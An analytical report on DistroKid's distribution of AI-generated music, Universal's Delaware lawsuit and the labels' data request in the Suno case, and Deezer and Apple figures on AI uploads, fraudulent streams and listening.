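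DistroKid's checks matter most because of its size. The company says it delivers about 40% of all new music, for more than four million artists (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). According to court filings cited by Houghton (2026) in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, DistroKid sent nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months. That is about 66,000 a day, and more than half of everything the service received.

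DistroKid may also handle a large share of AI-generated music. Boles cites a report by the Streaming Integrity Initiative on 1,551 AI-made tracks that people entered in its charts between January and March 2026. DistroKid distributed 75.8% of them, and Suno generated 90.4%.

These tracks probably aren't typical of all AI-generated music. If half of all new tracks were AI-generated and 75.8% of those came through DistroKid, AI-generated tracks from DistroKid would make up about 38% of all new music. DistroKid delivers only about 40% of new music in total, so about 95% of its deliveries would have to be AI-generated, which seems far too high for a company with millions of artists. People who enter their songs in an AI chart may be more likely than other uploaders to choose DistroKid.

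The distributor DistroKid uses AI-detection software and has recently been removing music. Houghton reports that it sometimes removed legitimate human artists and that its customer support was slow to help them. A distributor's mistake can do more damage than one by Spotify, because the song can disappear from every service at once.

### Universal's lawsuit and the request for DistroKid's data

Universal Music Group sued DistroKid in a federal court in Delaware on 15 September 2026. Houghton (2026), in *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*, reports that Universal accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of flooding streaming services with undisclosed AI-generated music. In October, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid hand over data for their case against Suno. Nehrkorn (2026), in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid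 zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen*, correctly describes this as a motion for evidence, although Houghton's October headline uses the word "sue".

The labels want to know how many tracks DistroKid's software analyses each month, how many it flags as AI-generated and how much those tracks earn. Suno argues that copyright law's "fair use" exception permits what it does. To counter this, the labels want to show that AI-generated music harms the market for human musicians. Suno doesn't track songs after its users export them, so the labels have turned to DistroKid, which distributes many of them. DistroKid says it is a third party in the case and will cooperate with the legal process. If the court made the data public, they would show whether the Streaming Integrity Initiative's figures are roughly accurate.

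Much of the Delaware lawsuit concerns music made by humans. Universal says DistroKid distributed sped-up and slowed-down versions of its recordings without permission, and kept sending some tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. AI detectors aren't designed to find such copies. Universal also says DistroKid presents itself as an ally against slop while delivering large amounts of it. Universal says the suit "is not about" clearly labeled AI music.

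The complaint lists 1,000 recordings. Statutory damages start at $750 per work and rise to $150,000 for wilful infringement, so the total could range from $750,000 to $150 million.

DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on 4 December. It calls the claim that its filters are inadequate "flat-out wrong" and says Universal sued "to hobble" a competitor. It also says that, out of tens of millions of recordings, Universal identifies only five cases in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that the streaming services hadn't flagged.

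DistroKid also argues that it earns nothing extra from bulk uploads because it charges a flat fee. That is true once someone has subscribed, but the flat fee also makes bulk uploading cheap and may attract customers who plan to do it.

DistroKid also argues that inflated streams would benefit Universal more than a distributor, because Universal has about 35% of the market for recorded music. This would be true only if the bots played Universal's own recordings. If they play someone else's and divert $1 million from the royalty pool, Universal loses about $350,000. DistroKid's better argument is that the same objections apply to CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, distributors that Universal owns.

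Universal's response is due on 15 January 2027. In an earlier case, Universal and two other companies sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in November 2024 for at least $500 million. The parties settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms, which left the question of distributors' duties open.

### Whether the policies have changed uploads or listening

Deezer's policy hasn't stopped the growth in AI-generated uploads. The company received nine times as many in October 2026 as when it started detecting them. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

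| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| November 2025, from Deezer (2025) | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days | – |

Between November and April, the number of other tracks barely changed, so AI-generated music accounted for essentially all the growth in uploads.

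Withholding tracks may still affect uploaders. Distributors send a song to many services at once, usually at no extra cost, so a spammer has little reason to leave out Deezer even if the song earns nothing there. Spotify has a much larger audience, so a change in its rules could do more to change how much people upload.

The effect on listening is also unclear. Apple says that fully AI-generated music gets less than 0.5% of listening on its service, compared with 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Fraud may explain why Deezer's share is higher despite its stricter policy. Up to 85% of the streams in Deezer's figure were fraudulent in 2025, and Apple may have excluded fraudulent plays from its own. Without fraud, the two services' shares could be about the same, which could mean that most AI-generated tracks attract few listeners whether or not they are recommended.

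More people on other services may be saving AI-generated music. In June 2026, Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms* quoted Deezer as saying that nearly half of the people who joined from another service had AI tracks in their playlists. By October the share was nearly 57%. These people chose to leave their old service, so they may not be typical of its listeners.

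The best evidence that a policy can change listening is a peer-reviewed study of AI labels from March 2026, described by Music Business Worldwide. People in the study engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when a human had composed it. A musician whose work is wrongly labelled could therefore lose listeners, even on a service that still recommends her songs and pays her in full.
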